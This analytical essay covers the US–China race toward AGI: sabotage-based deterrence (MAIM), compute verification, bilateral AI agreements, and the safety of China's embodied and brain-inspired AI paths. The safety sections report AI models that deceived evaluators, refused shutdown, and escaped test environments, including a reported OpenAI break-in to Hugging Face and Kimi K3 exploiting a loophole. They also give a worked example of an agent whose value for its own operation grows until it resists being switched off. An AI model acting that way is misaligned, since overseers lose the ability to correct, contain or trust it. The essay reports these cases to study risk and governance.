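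The usual objection to Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is that intentions can change faster than rivals can respond. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party would recognize the importance of AGI. He also started an investment fund that profits from the build-out he recommended, though his prediction could still be right. Even Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say only that China is not "presently" racing, and they wrote before the Five-Year Plan made exploring general AI a national task.

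If China decided to race, it could move money and researchers within a year or so, and its chip programme shows that the state can organise a large effort. It couldn't produce the missing chips nearly as fast, so other countries would have some warning of a Chinese race to scale up language models. A path that needed little computing power would give less warning, so the argument about sudden changes of intent is strongest for the alternative paths. These paths also have the least proof that they work, and Beijing would have little reason to stake everything on one of them before a laboratory had shown a striking result.

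Overreacting and being caught by surprise are both harmful, so good information is valuable. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress for the lack of caution in building the bomb. It recommends tracking Chinese AI through data centres' electricity use, chip smuggling, and lists of the most important institutions and researchers. The list of researchers would probably be the most useful of these for tracking the alternative paths.

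## Deterrence, verification and preventive attack

Strategic stability means that no rival gains by striking first or rushing to arm. A race to AGI could upset it years before anyone builds AGI, because a government that expects to fall permanently behind has a reason to act while it still can. Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, writes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that the path to war most relevant to the race is preventive attack, in which a state tries to stop a rival's progress before it becomes a threat. The attacker could use missiles, hackers, saboteurs or assassins against data centres, chip factories, power stations or researchers.

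### Real prizes and believed ones

Such an attack can happen only if a leader wants to use force and deterrence fails. Mueller argues that both depend more on what leaders believe about AGI than on what it can do. The table is an inference from that distinction.

| Step | Does the first-mover prize have to be real? | Who has to believe in it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals hurry and take fewer precautions | No | At least one of them |
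| The side behind attacks to avoid permanent inferiority | No | The side behind |
| The leader attacks to keep its lead | No | The leader |
| A nuclear power builds more weapons for fear of being disarmed | No | That power |
| The winner disarms its rival or dictates terms | Yes | Nobody |

Whether Beijing attempts sabotage could depend on how likely it thinks American dominance is, even if the technology is the same. As a hypothetical example, suppose Beijing rated the harm from American dominance at 100 and expected sabotage to halve its likelihood. If Beijing thought dominance was 20 per cent likely, sabotage would reduce the expected harm by 10. Beijing would hold back if it rated the harm from sabotage itself, including the risk of war, at 20. If it thought dominance was 60 per cent likely, sabotage would reduce the expected harm by 30, and Beijing might try it.

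President Donald Trump seems to believe that there is a prize for winning the AI race. "Whoever wins SI wins," he told reporters on 20 November 2026, according to *Bessent* (Frudd 2026). SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI. In September he had put the American lead at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but Raschka's comparison of publicly available models puts it at about three months. A president who thinks he is far ahead has little reason to attack out of fear, but he could overreact if he suddenly learned that the lead was small.

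China's leaders may not want to attack American laboratories. Mueller suggests that they might prefer to be fast followers, letting the Americans reach AGI first and then putting it to better use. In that case, spying would serve them better than sabotage, which would destroy the research they hoped to copy. Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, finds that neither government is yet acting as if decisive defeat were near (Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*).

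### Whether AGI could disarm a nuclear power

The most dangerous capability a first mover could gain would be the ability to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that AGI could provide it. The attack would have to succeed against every weapon on the first attempt, without a realistic rehearsal. If a country had 300 weapons and an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one independently, the chance of destroying them all would be only about 5 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per weapon, it would rise to 74 per cent, so a large enough improvement in reliability would matter.

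However, Fearon expects the defender to respond. It can build decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and make some choices by tossing a coin, which no AI could predict. If the attacker's missile defences became very good, the defender could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities, as criminals smuggle drugs. He concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but thinks nuclear weapons might not be the main worry in that case.

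If Fearon is right, reaching AGI first wouldn't let a country safely invade or dictate terms to a nuclear power, so there is much less reason to race or to attack. But the fear of being disarmed could still start a nuclear build-up. China would probably feel that fear sooner than the United States, because it has far fewer nuclear weapons.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes the best-known plan for keeping the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and Wang is now Meta's AI chief. The three argue that a rival that builds a superintelligence can dominate everyone else if it controls the system, and endangers everyone if it loses control. They therefore expect other powers to disable the project before either happens, and they predict that no government will rush to build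 a superintelligence because every government knows this.

The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They combine it with keeping advanced chips away from dangerous groups and staying competitive in AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage might escalate, from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or the chip supply chain. It adds that such a standoff may arise by default.

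MAIM can work only if leaders believe in a first-mover advantage. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* summarises the plan's first premise as the claim that superintelligence leads to world domination. A government that expected AGI to spread slowly through the economy would have no reason to risk a war over a rival's training run.

RAND's analysts gave an early critique in Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). Mazarr has since restated the main objections:

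- **The threat isn't credible.** Neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.
- **There is no clear line to cross.** Superintelligence will probably arrive in many small steps, and intelligence about a rival's progress will rarely be good enough to justify a war.
- **A fast enough project escapes.** A side that reached superintelligence before the attack came could use it to block the attack.
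- **The standoff is jumpy.** Each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and a misreading could start a war.

Mazarr also thinks the analogy with the Cold War is backwards. Nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could disarm the other and both could retaliate, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that powerful states would threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right stabilising measures could turn this impulse into deterrence. This is a fair answer to the objection that the doctrine itself creates the danger. It helps less with the missing threshold, because a state can't be deterred from crossing a line that neither side can locate. A defender of MAIM could add that hackers need only corrupt one important training run, not hit hundreds of sites. But an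 attack that subtle might fail to deter anyone, because it could look like an ordinary bug.

Mueller points out that a threat to retaliate in kind may not deter a state losing the race, which might gladly trade damage to its own AI for damage to the leader's, as a chess player would give up a rook to take a queen.

RAND analysts have proposed alternatives that rely on resilience. Mazarr suggests that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, improve their intelligence gathering, keep up in AI, and protect their infrastructure well enough that no attack could cripple it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise argues that the United States should prepare for AGI whatever course it takes, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

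### A rival that needs few chips

Most proposals for deterrence and verification assume that a rival's project will need enormous data centres. Mazarr is an exception. He expects superintelligence to need methods beyond today's language models, and argues that a greater variety of paths would make progress more uneven and gradual, which should calm everyone. He doesn't discuss whether anyone could observe that progress. The conclusions below about a rival that needs few chips, or whose work looks like ordinary robotics, are inferences unless attributed to a source.

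Alternative research paths would weaken intelligence warning most. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that progress toward superintelligence is already harder to observe than MAIM assumes. A training cluster at least needs a building, a power supply and many chips, while a promising spiking network might need only a few racks of computers in a university. An embodied path would need thousands of robots and people to train them. These would be easy to see, but in a satellite photograph the project would look the same as a company training robots to pack boxes.

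Analysts would have to watch people and results instead. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably building a bomb. If Zhu's team or CASIA's brain researchers suddenly stopped publishing after a strong result, that would be a similar clue, though it could also mean that they had found something worth patenting.

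A false alarm would also be harder to correct. Beijing can now point to its lack of giant training clusters as evidence that it isn't about to win. That evidence would not reassure an American official who believed China had found a path needing few chips, and China could hardly prove that none of its laboratories had found one. CSET's warnings could therefore make the rivalry more dangerous if officials took them as proof of a hidden breakthrough, which CSET has not claimed.

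Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, thinks the most dangerous period is the long one before AGI, when states must guess at one another's progress. In her chapter, she suggests that a faster and more open race might therefore be safer. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, in effect replies that speed makes developers cut corners. Unfamiliar research paths would be bad by Kreps's reasoning because they would prolong the guessing, but Brundage might welcome any path that slowed development.

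Sabotage would be less effective if the rival's work were spread over dozens of laboratories and robot factories. In the invented example above, sabotage was worth 30 because it halved a 60 per cent risk. Against such dispersed work it might reduce the risk by only a tenth, and would then be worth 6, less than the 20 needed to justify it. A path that is hard to sabotage therefore weakens MAIM's deterrent, but it also weakens the temptation to attack. However, if only a few people had the key knowledge, an attacker might target them, as has happened to nuclear scientists in Iran.

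Export controls would also be much less effective. The United States could try to restrict robot parts instead of chips, but China makes most of the world's humanoid robots and could more easily withhold parts from other countries than be deprived of them.

### Counting chips and measuring text

Brundage describes how inspectors might verify an agreement on AI through "compute accounting". A chip can perform a limited number of operations per second, and a few companies make the best chips, so inspectors could in principle learn where the chips are and what they have been used for. The aim is to reduce "dark compute", or unaccounted-for processing power, to an acceptable level. He says this is feasible for the most advanced systems but not for the many smaller ones.

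How many missing chips are acceptable depends on the path to AGI. Suppose a country had the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips, and inspectors could account for 99 per cent of them. At a typical efficiency, the other 10,000 would need about four years to train a model on the scale of xAI's Grok 4, so inspectors would probably catch a cheat. If another path to AGI needed a hundredth as much computing, the same 10,000 chips would finish in two weeks. To bring that back to four years, inspectors would have to account for all but 100 of the million chips.

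Brundage would also make access to new chips conditional on good behaviour, with the option of switching the chips off remotely. Neither measure would threaten a country whose best project didn't need new chips.

This case is still hypothetical. Several of the alternative systems build on Alibaba's language models, so inspectors who watched Alibaba would see the first stage of their development. But anyone can download those models, and watching Alibaba would reveal nothing about what another laboratory did with them.

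A different approach is to limit what AI can do instead of how many chips it uses. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Each developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to set the limits.

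Perplexity is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of a model's loss. A loss of 2.67 gives a perplexity of about 14, which means the uncertainty in predicting the next token equals that of a choice among 14 equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity, so the agreed limit would be a minimum.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected that a limit on perplexity would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning.

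His objections apply even more strongly to the alternative paths, though this is again an inference. Perplexity can be measured for SpikingBrain, which predicts text, but not for a network that only moves a robot's arm. BIGAI could give TongTong a better planner or a richer set of values without improving its text prediction. A limit on perplexity would therefore hold back language models, leave the other paths open, and give developers everywhere a reason to try them.

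Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two arms control specialists, say that AI falls into a "dead zone" because its civilian and military uses look alike and are deeply mixed together. Inspections thorough enough to detect cheating would expose military and commercial secrets. They suggest a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for instance by using distinct hardware. This could help with drones, but it wouldn't reveal a civilian laboratory's progress toward AGI.

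NIPP, an American defence think tank, rejects treating AI as a weapon that countries can count and cap. It also argues that China would benefit if it sped up while everyone else slowed down. A verified agreement would bind China too, so this second argument is strongest where verification fails, as it might for a research path that needs few chips.

### What crisis games can add

No AGI crisis has yet occurred, so researchers use games to simulate one. The most extensive published account is *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), which draws on 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising over four years. Players lead governments and technology companies and decide what to research, what to regulate and whom to trust, while facilitators determine the results. Races tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players often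 reached international agreements but had trouble making them last, and cybersecurity mattered a great deal because research was valuable enough to steal.

These findings are plausible but weak evidence about what governments would do. The players know the game is about the dangers of AI, and they lose nothing if they start a war. The designers also decide in advance how quickly AI improves and what it can do, both of which are in dispute. If a game makes AGI decisive, its players will probably race for it. The conclusions come from the facilitators' experience running the sessions, not from a controlled comparison.

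RAND's mathematical model of the race does not use role-play, but it too assumes that each side weighs the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks.

A more useful game for this subject would give two groups of officials the same crisis but different evidence. One group would learn that China was filling a huge data centre with chips, and the other that a robotics institute had gone quiet. If the second group responded more slowly, or was more inclined to assume the worst, the result would help show how people handle poor evidence.

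### Robots and swarms in the Chinese military

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) expects "intelligentised warfare" (智能化战争), in which AI helps find targets, make decisions and control unmanned weapons. China's 2019 defence white paper said this kind of war was on the horizon. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says the PLA has tried to use AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

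An army could use embodied AI to carry supplies, search buildings or clear mines. In September 2025 the PLA paraded four-legged "robot wolves" through Beijing, but the parade did not show how well they work in the field.

Swarms are probably more important. If 100 cheap drones attack a ship with 60 interceptors, at least 40 get through even if every interceptor hits. The drones also share information and divide up targets, so the swarm can carry on after losing some drones. Swarms need large numbers of cheap drones, which China is very good at making, but they don't need general intelligence. The PLA would want them even if nobody in Beijing believed in AGI, so military spending on swarms is poor evidence of a path to AGI.

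Human control of a swarm depends on the radio link between the drones and their operator, which an enemy will try to jam. A drone that has lost its link must either give up or choose a target by itself, and armies on both sides have a reason to prefer that it choose. Frudd reports that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

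The two governments talked about AI more in the autumn of 2026 than one would expect of rivals in a race. Their negotiators discussed it during trade talks in September, which Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. A few days later, Xi Jinping and Trump met in Washington and, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), agreed to set up a channel for handling incidents involving AI and a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", due to meet by November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

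Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced in November that the United States and China had established an AI dialogue. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to share "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent said they would take the dialogue further at the next summit, in Shenzhen.

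A channel for incidents could prevent some of the accidents that worry MAIM's critics. If an AI agent in one country broke into a power company in the other, a quick call might stop the break-in from looking like an act of war. But as the Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out, the White House announcement didn't say which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. A call also can't prove that one side's explanation of what a robotics institute is doing is true.

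In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI. Bessent said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. According to Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said more generally that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control".

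This is weaker in form than the agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden in Lima in November 2024, when the White House put in writing that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is broader in scope, but nobody has defined a "major" action. A general could approve a drone swarm's attack and leave the choice of targets to the drones, and both governments could still say that a person had been involved. Liao warns that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure will come to rely on the machine's recommendation.

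None of this has slowed the competition. Trump said after the Washington summit that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and the Commerce Department tightened the chip rules three days before the meeting in Shenzhen. Bessent said America's best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was to keep its laboratories ahead. Still, Trump told Fox News after the Shenzhen meeting that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

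### WAICO

China has also built its own international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. AI Central's *China Plants The Flag* counts ten African members and notes that no major Western democracy signed.

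WAICO's founding agreement says that AI should be beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). In practice, WAICO emphasises access to AI. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* describes the body as a counterweight to Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing supplies of chips and minerals. AI Central cites a study of 15 other AI governance bodies that found none of the eight Western or like-minded ones put development at the centre of its agenda, so WAICO offers poorer countries a focus on development that they weren't getting elsewhere.

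By November, China had ratified the agreement and the organisation had 38 founding members, according to Mchunu (2026) in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members*. The foreign ministry said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and building skills in the Global South. These aims have little to do with inspecting laboratories or preventing a race between China and the United States, which isn't a member. Setting up such a body suits a government that expects to gain influence by having many countries use its AI, but a government that also hoped to reach AGI first would lose nothing by doing so.

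## Safety of the alternative systems and China's rules for them

A race to AGI would be less dangerous if the winning system were safe by design. Zhu Songchun says people fear AI because they distrust large models. He divides trust into two levels, confidence in what a system can do and agreement with its values. Hannas and colleagues interpret Zhu as proposing an inner value system to replace the guardrails that developers add to language models. Two other arguments for the alternative systems are that people can inspect their architecture and that contact with the world keeps them from making things up.

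### Values from the start

Developers of language models correct bad answers and hope the corrections carry over to new questions. Hannas and colleagues doubt they will. They cite a study that put the same ethical dilemmas to several models in different languages and found that even a single model's answers varied with the language. They argue that "good" and "bad" are only words for these models to predict.

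Built-in values also have to carry over to new situations. Suppose a household agent that values tidiness and its owner's comfort finds papers spread across the floor. It stacks them neatly and ruins the order its owner had put them in. The agent had reasonable values but didn't know what they required here. It would have to learn that from people, as a language model does.

The values may also change after the designers set them. In BIGAI's equations, an agent's values change over time along with its skills, and the lowest level of values includes the agent's own safety. Suppose an agent gives its owner's instructions a weight of 8 and its own continued operation a weight of 5, so it lets the owner switch it off. If experience raises the second weight to 9, the agent has a reason to resist being switched off.

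Leaving such drives out does not guarantee safety. According to the Korean news site OhmyNews (2026), China's latest safety framework discusses models that deceived their evaluators and refused commands to shut down. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), a commentary on the website of the Party journal *Qiushi*, attributes the break-in to an agent with too narrow a goal. Zhong writes that a capable agent with enough tools can combine hundreds of small operations into a route its designers never imagined. This applies to TongTong as much as to a language model, and designers have less idea which routes to look for when an agent sets its own tasks.

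### The scout experiment

Zhu's group tested a way of aligning robots with people, described in Yuan, Gao and colleagues' *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (*Science Robotics*, 2022). The robots were three simulated scouts in a browser game. They had to cross a 20-by-20-square map while balancing four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring, and collecting gold. Only the human player was told how much each goal mattered. In each round, every scout proposed a route, and the player accepted or rejected it.

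The scouts learned from these answers by assuming that an accepted route probably fitted the player's priorities better than a rejected one. They also assumed that the player was trying to teach them, and would choose the combination of answers that brought their estimate of those priorities closest to the truth. If a player rejected a fast route that passed up gold, for example, the scouts could infer that gold mattered more than they had thought.

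Yuan and colleagues divided 135 people into three equal groups. The scores in the table show how closely the scouts' final ranking of the goals matched the true ranking, with 1 meaning a perfect match and 0 meaning no relation.

| Group | What the scouts told the player | Scouts' score | Did players get better at judging the scouts' priorities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal only | The route | 0.2 | No |
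| Brief explanation | The route and its main benefit | 0.4 | Yes |
| Full explanation | Benefits, costs and the scouts' current priorities | 0.5 | Yes, and they ended up the most accurate |

Four goals make six pairs. Ignoring ties, a score of 0.5 means the scouts put about three quarters of the pairs in the right order, and 0.2 means 60 per cent. Explanations clearly helped, though the difference between 0.4 and 0.5 was not statistically significant.

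This result is good for communication between people and machines, but limited for safety. The explanations didn't measurably change how much players trusted the scouts. Yuan and colleagues suggest this may be because the scouts always reached their destination and were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake. The game didn't test whether a robot would stop when told to or refuse a dangerous order. The scouts' fast learning also relies on an assumption that would fail if a player wanted to mislead them.

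The experiment is also odd support for building values in from the start, because the scouts began by giving all four goals equal weight and then adopted the player's priorities. The designers did build in the list of goals, so a player who cared about noise could not teach the scouts to be quiet.

BIGAI has since studied robots that do household chores. In *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints*, Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025) developed a benchmark of everyday activities in which a robot has to respect both a person's preferences and physical limits. They start with a robot equipped with a large language model, so any weakness in the model could carry over to the robot.

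CASIA made SpikingBrain by converting Alibaba's Qwen into a network that sends numbers as pulses, which doesn't give it better goals. The conversion made the newer model worse at following instructions, so converting a model can disturb what it has learned. Safety results for Qwen therefore can't replace tests of SpikingBrain.

Outsiders can test language models because they can run them. HK01's *管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026) reports that Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, monitors 47 of the most advanced models. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that the American company Frontier Security found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had exploited a loophole in its closed test environment. Testers would need similar access to TongTong to say whether it is safer. Until then, a lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of its safety, since it may only mean that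 fewer people have tried to cause one.

### Reading an agent's plans

The argument that people can inspect these systems' plans is stronger than the argument about values. Before it acts, TongTong is supposed to diagram the scene its actions are meant to produce. If the diagram showed a cat in the oven, someone could stop TongTong. A robot with a world model could likewise show the predicted result of a movement before making it.

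In the scout game, the software filled in its explanations from the same estimates that the scouts used to plan, so the explanations described the real reasons for the plans. A language model generates its explanation the same way it generates any other text, so the explanation may not match the calculation behind its answer.

Players who saw only the proposed routes got no better at judging what the scouts valued. This raises doubts about the Tong test, which also infers an agent's values from its behaviour. If four simple priorities in a game are hard to infer from behaviour alone, a whole personality is probably harder.

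But even a readable plan can depend on perception that people can't inspect. TongTong's diagram might show "cup on shelf" when the object is an open jar of acid, and the mistake would be inside a neural network as opaque as any other. Many of the robot systems described earlier don't produce a readable plan at all, because they turn camera images directly into movements.

### Grounding and bodily harm

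Hannas and colleagues attribute false output to the way neural networks fill gaps between the examples they have learned. They argue that a language model, unlike the brain, doesn't store facts separately from its guesses. Sensors could catch some errors. For example, a robot that expects a full cup will detect the error when it lifts an empty one. But a robot's sensors can't check the date of a treaty. The robot's own model is also usually a neural network, so it still fills gaps with guesses.

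Robots can also misjudge an obstacle, treat an unfinished task as complete, or keep issuing movement commands when they lack information, according to the law firm Han Kun's *汉坤具身智能数据合规与治理系列（四）：AI治理*. The firm notes that a chatbot's wrong instruction may only need correcting, while the same error in a machine that controls an arm or a door lock can injure someone. It recommends limits on speed, force and space that work independently of the model, which are the kind of guardrails that inner values were supposed to make unnecessary.

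Physical systems also take longer to test. To be 95 per cent confident that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, a tester needs about 30,000 attempts without a failure. At 30 seconds each, that takes one robot 250 hours. If the robot keeps learning afterwards, the result describes only its earlier version, and the tester has to decide how much of the test to repeat. Developers could freeze the robot's learning between tests, but they would lose some of the continual learning that makes the approach attractive.

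Robots that share what they learn could also share mistakes. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, Jeff Wu, an engineer at Anthropic, said that people drive dangerously but don't all swerve into pedestrians at once, whereas a single software update could make every self-driving car fail together. Hu Xia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory said at the same conference that robots would bring more problems than the attacks already seen from software, and called for safety policies and tools soon.

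On present evidence, being easier to inspect is a potential safety advantage of some alternative designs, but continual learning in a body is a serious disadvantage. A planner that people can inspect and that stops learning before deployment would probably be easier to make safe than one that keeps learning after deployment, whatever values either started with.

### Whose values

In their report on Wuhan, Hannas and colleagues write that developers inject values into the AI partly to safeguard the Chinese Communist Party's priorities. They wrote in their earlier report that an AGI driven by "socialist Party values" would reinforce state ideology, "potentially forever".

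The evidence for this claim is weaker than the wording suggests. The Wuhan report supports it with a note that cites the earlier report and the Tong test paper. In the earlier report, Zhu says that large models must understand "human value orientation" before people can rely on them in areas important to the economy and people's livelihoods. The Tong test's categories run from self-value to social value and group value. None of this mentions the Party. Hannas and colleagues make the link from the group to the Party themselves.

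The worry is still reasonable, because BIGAI depends on the state, Zhu sits on a state advisory body, and "group value" is vague enough for an official to define. Hannas and colleagues also suggest that the state has a motive to prefer the alternatives, because large models are opaque and therefore hard to censor. But this motive can't be very strong. China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence count reported by The Korea Times, and its rules already require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Chinese AI in general is therefore built to reflect state values, and the alternative paths would at most build them in more deeply.

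An AI that obeys the state isn't necessarily safe for people. Suppose a chemical plant leaks and local officials order the city's AI to keep quiet. An obedient system would leave residents breathing the fumes, while the officials would consider a system out of control if it put residents' safety first and warned them. The Chinese word 安全 covers both "safety" and "security", so a document can promise 安全 without specifying which takes priority.

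In an interview with the *People's Daily* (人民日报, 2026), Zeng Yi of CASIA said that training on human feedback would probably not work on a superintelligence. He thinks such an AI would be safer if it developed its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism instead of relying on rules instilled from outside. An AI of this kind might warn the residents, but it might also reach moral conclusions that nobody else accepts, and people would have less authority to overrule it. The Party's own newspaper printed the idea even though an AI with its own conscience could disobey the Party too.

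### Which rules reach a laboratory

China has no single law on AI safety. The broadest document is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which TC260, a national standards committee, published in September under the guidance of the internet regulator. It follows versions from 2024 and 2025. The new version lists the risks of agents and of embodied AI separately. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, told CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that this is because what an agent does online can now affect the physical world.

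OhmyNews reports that the framework would give each agent its own identity, only the permissions it needs, and a human who approves its riskier actions. When an agent is retired, its operator should cancel its credentials and shut down any leftover processes. The framework also has five grades of risk.

| Rule | Binding? | Does it reach a system still in the laboratory? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | No | Yes, through its guidelines on research and development |
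| Interim Measures for generative AI services (2023) | Yes | No, unless someone offers the system to the public |
| National standards on training data (2025) | No, they are recommendations | Developers can choose to follow them |
| Laws on product quality, liability and workplace safety | Yes | Mostly once someone sells or uses the machine, or it hurts somebody |

Wen says regulators can still judge companies against the framework, so it may have more influence than its legal status suggests. In May 2026, several government departments issued a separate policy on agents that also tries to set a minimum level of safety while leaving room for innovation.

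The Interim Measures require providers whose services could sway public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures cover services that generate content such as text, images, audio and video, so a talking robot could fall under them, while one that only moves boxes probably would not. Han Kun warns robot makers that using a registered model doesn't make the whole robot compliant, because the registration may cover a different version, function or set of test conditions.

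TongTong, Darwin Monkey and most of the robot models are research systems, so China's binding AI rules hardly apply to them until someone offers them as a public service. This exemption is convenient for scientists and sensible for a narrow research program, but it is a serious gap for anything close to AGI, which could do harm before its release. One of the OpenAI models in the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased at the time, so a Chinese rule that began with public release would not have covered it.

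### The *Qiushi* essay

Official language on loss of control has become much stronger. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the risks that American researchers warned about that September. In the preface to the new framework, TC260 writes that AI shows a "self-accelerating" trend through recursive self-improvement, and that its speed and direction might exceed human prediction and control. Leaders of Chinese laboratories now discuss recursive self-improvement openly too, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Tencent's chief AI scientist calls it "a very plain idea".

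On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, published an essay signed Qing Yuan, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"). The essay says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also says that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. It lists embodied AI among the advances that keep producing new risks.

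The analyst Matt Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to a post by jacquesthibs. The post also notes that some may read the essay as the journal's own view and that it doesn't call for slowing down. The warning is one sentence in a paragraph that also covers faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Much of the rest of the essay is about the gap between rich and poor countries and about unnamed states that restrict exports. The essay recommends firm red lines but also "reasonable" room for industry to experiment, and suggests that countries begin with easy subjects such as disaster relief.

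The essay is good evidence that the Party allows its theorists to discuss extinction as a real possibility. It would be better evidence of a policy change if a binding rule for laboratories followed. It also fits badly with the idea that Beijing wants to reach AGI first whatever the risks, though a government can fear a technology and still want to control it before its rivals do.

### Whether competition has weakened safety work

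The Korea Times reports that Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. But on 15 September the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called for prompt safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, made the clearest remark in favour of speed. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks Americans were debating, and said developers "may need to speed up their pace" to feel those risks too. He also acknowledged the need for balance. Huawei sells AI chips, so it would profit from faster development. TC260 makes innovation the "first priority" in its safety principles. OhmyNews reports that the framework also counts supply cut-offs caused by foreign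 export controls as a risk inherent in AI, which brings rivalry into the definition of safety.

There are also counterexamples. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote a paper warning that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". Zhipu's plan for AGI research makes "extreme safety governance" a priority. The safety framework has had a new edition every year while competition with the United States grew fiercer. Zeng told the *People's Daily* that it would be better to slow down a little and lay a solid foundation for safety than to rush.

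This evidence doesn't show whether competition has reduced safety work in China. Most of it consists of statements, and the framework is voluntary. Kimi K3's escape from its test environment doesn't show that Moonshot hurried, since American models have also escaped theirs. Better evidence would be a laboratory skipping a safety test to meet a launch date, or delaying a launch because of a failed test. The share of their scarce chips that Chinese developers use for safety tests would be even more informative.

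Competitive pressure probably differs between the alternative paths. BIGAI has state money and no product deadline, so it can work slowly. Robot companies have taken billions of dollars from investors who expect sales, and some of their rivals are already putting machines into factories. If competition erodes safety work on the alternative paths, it will probably do so first at the robot companies, where a mistake can physically injure someone.
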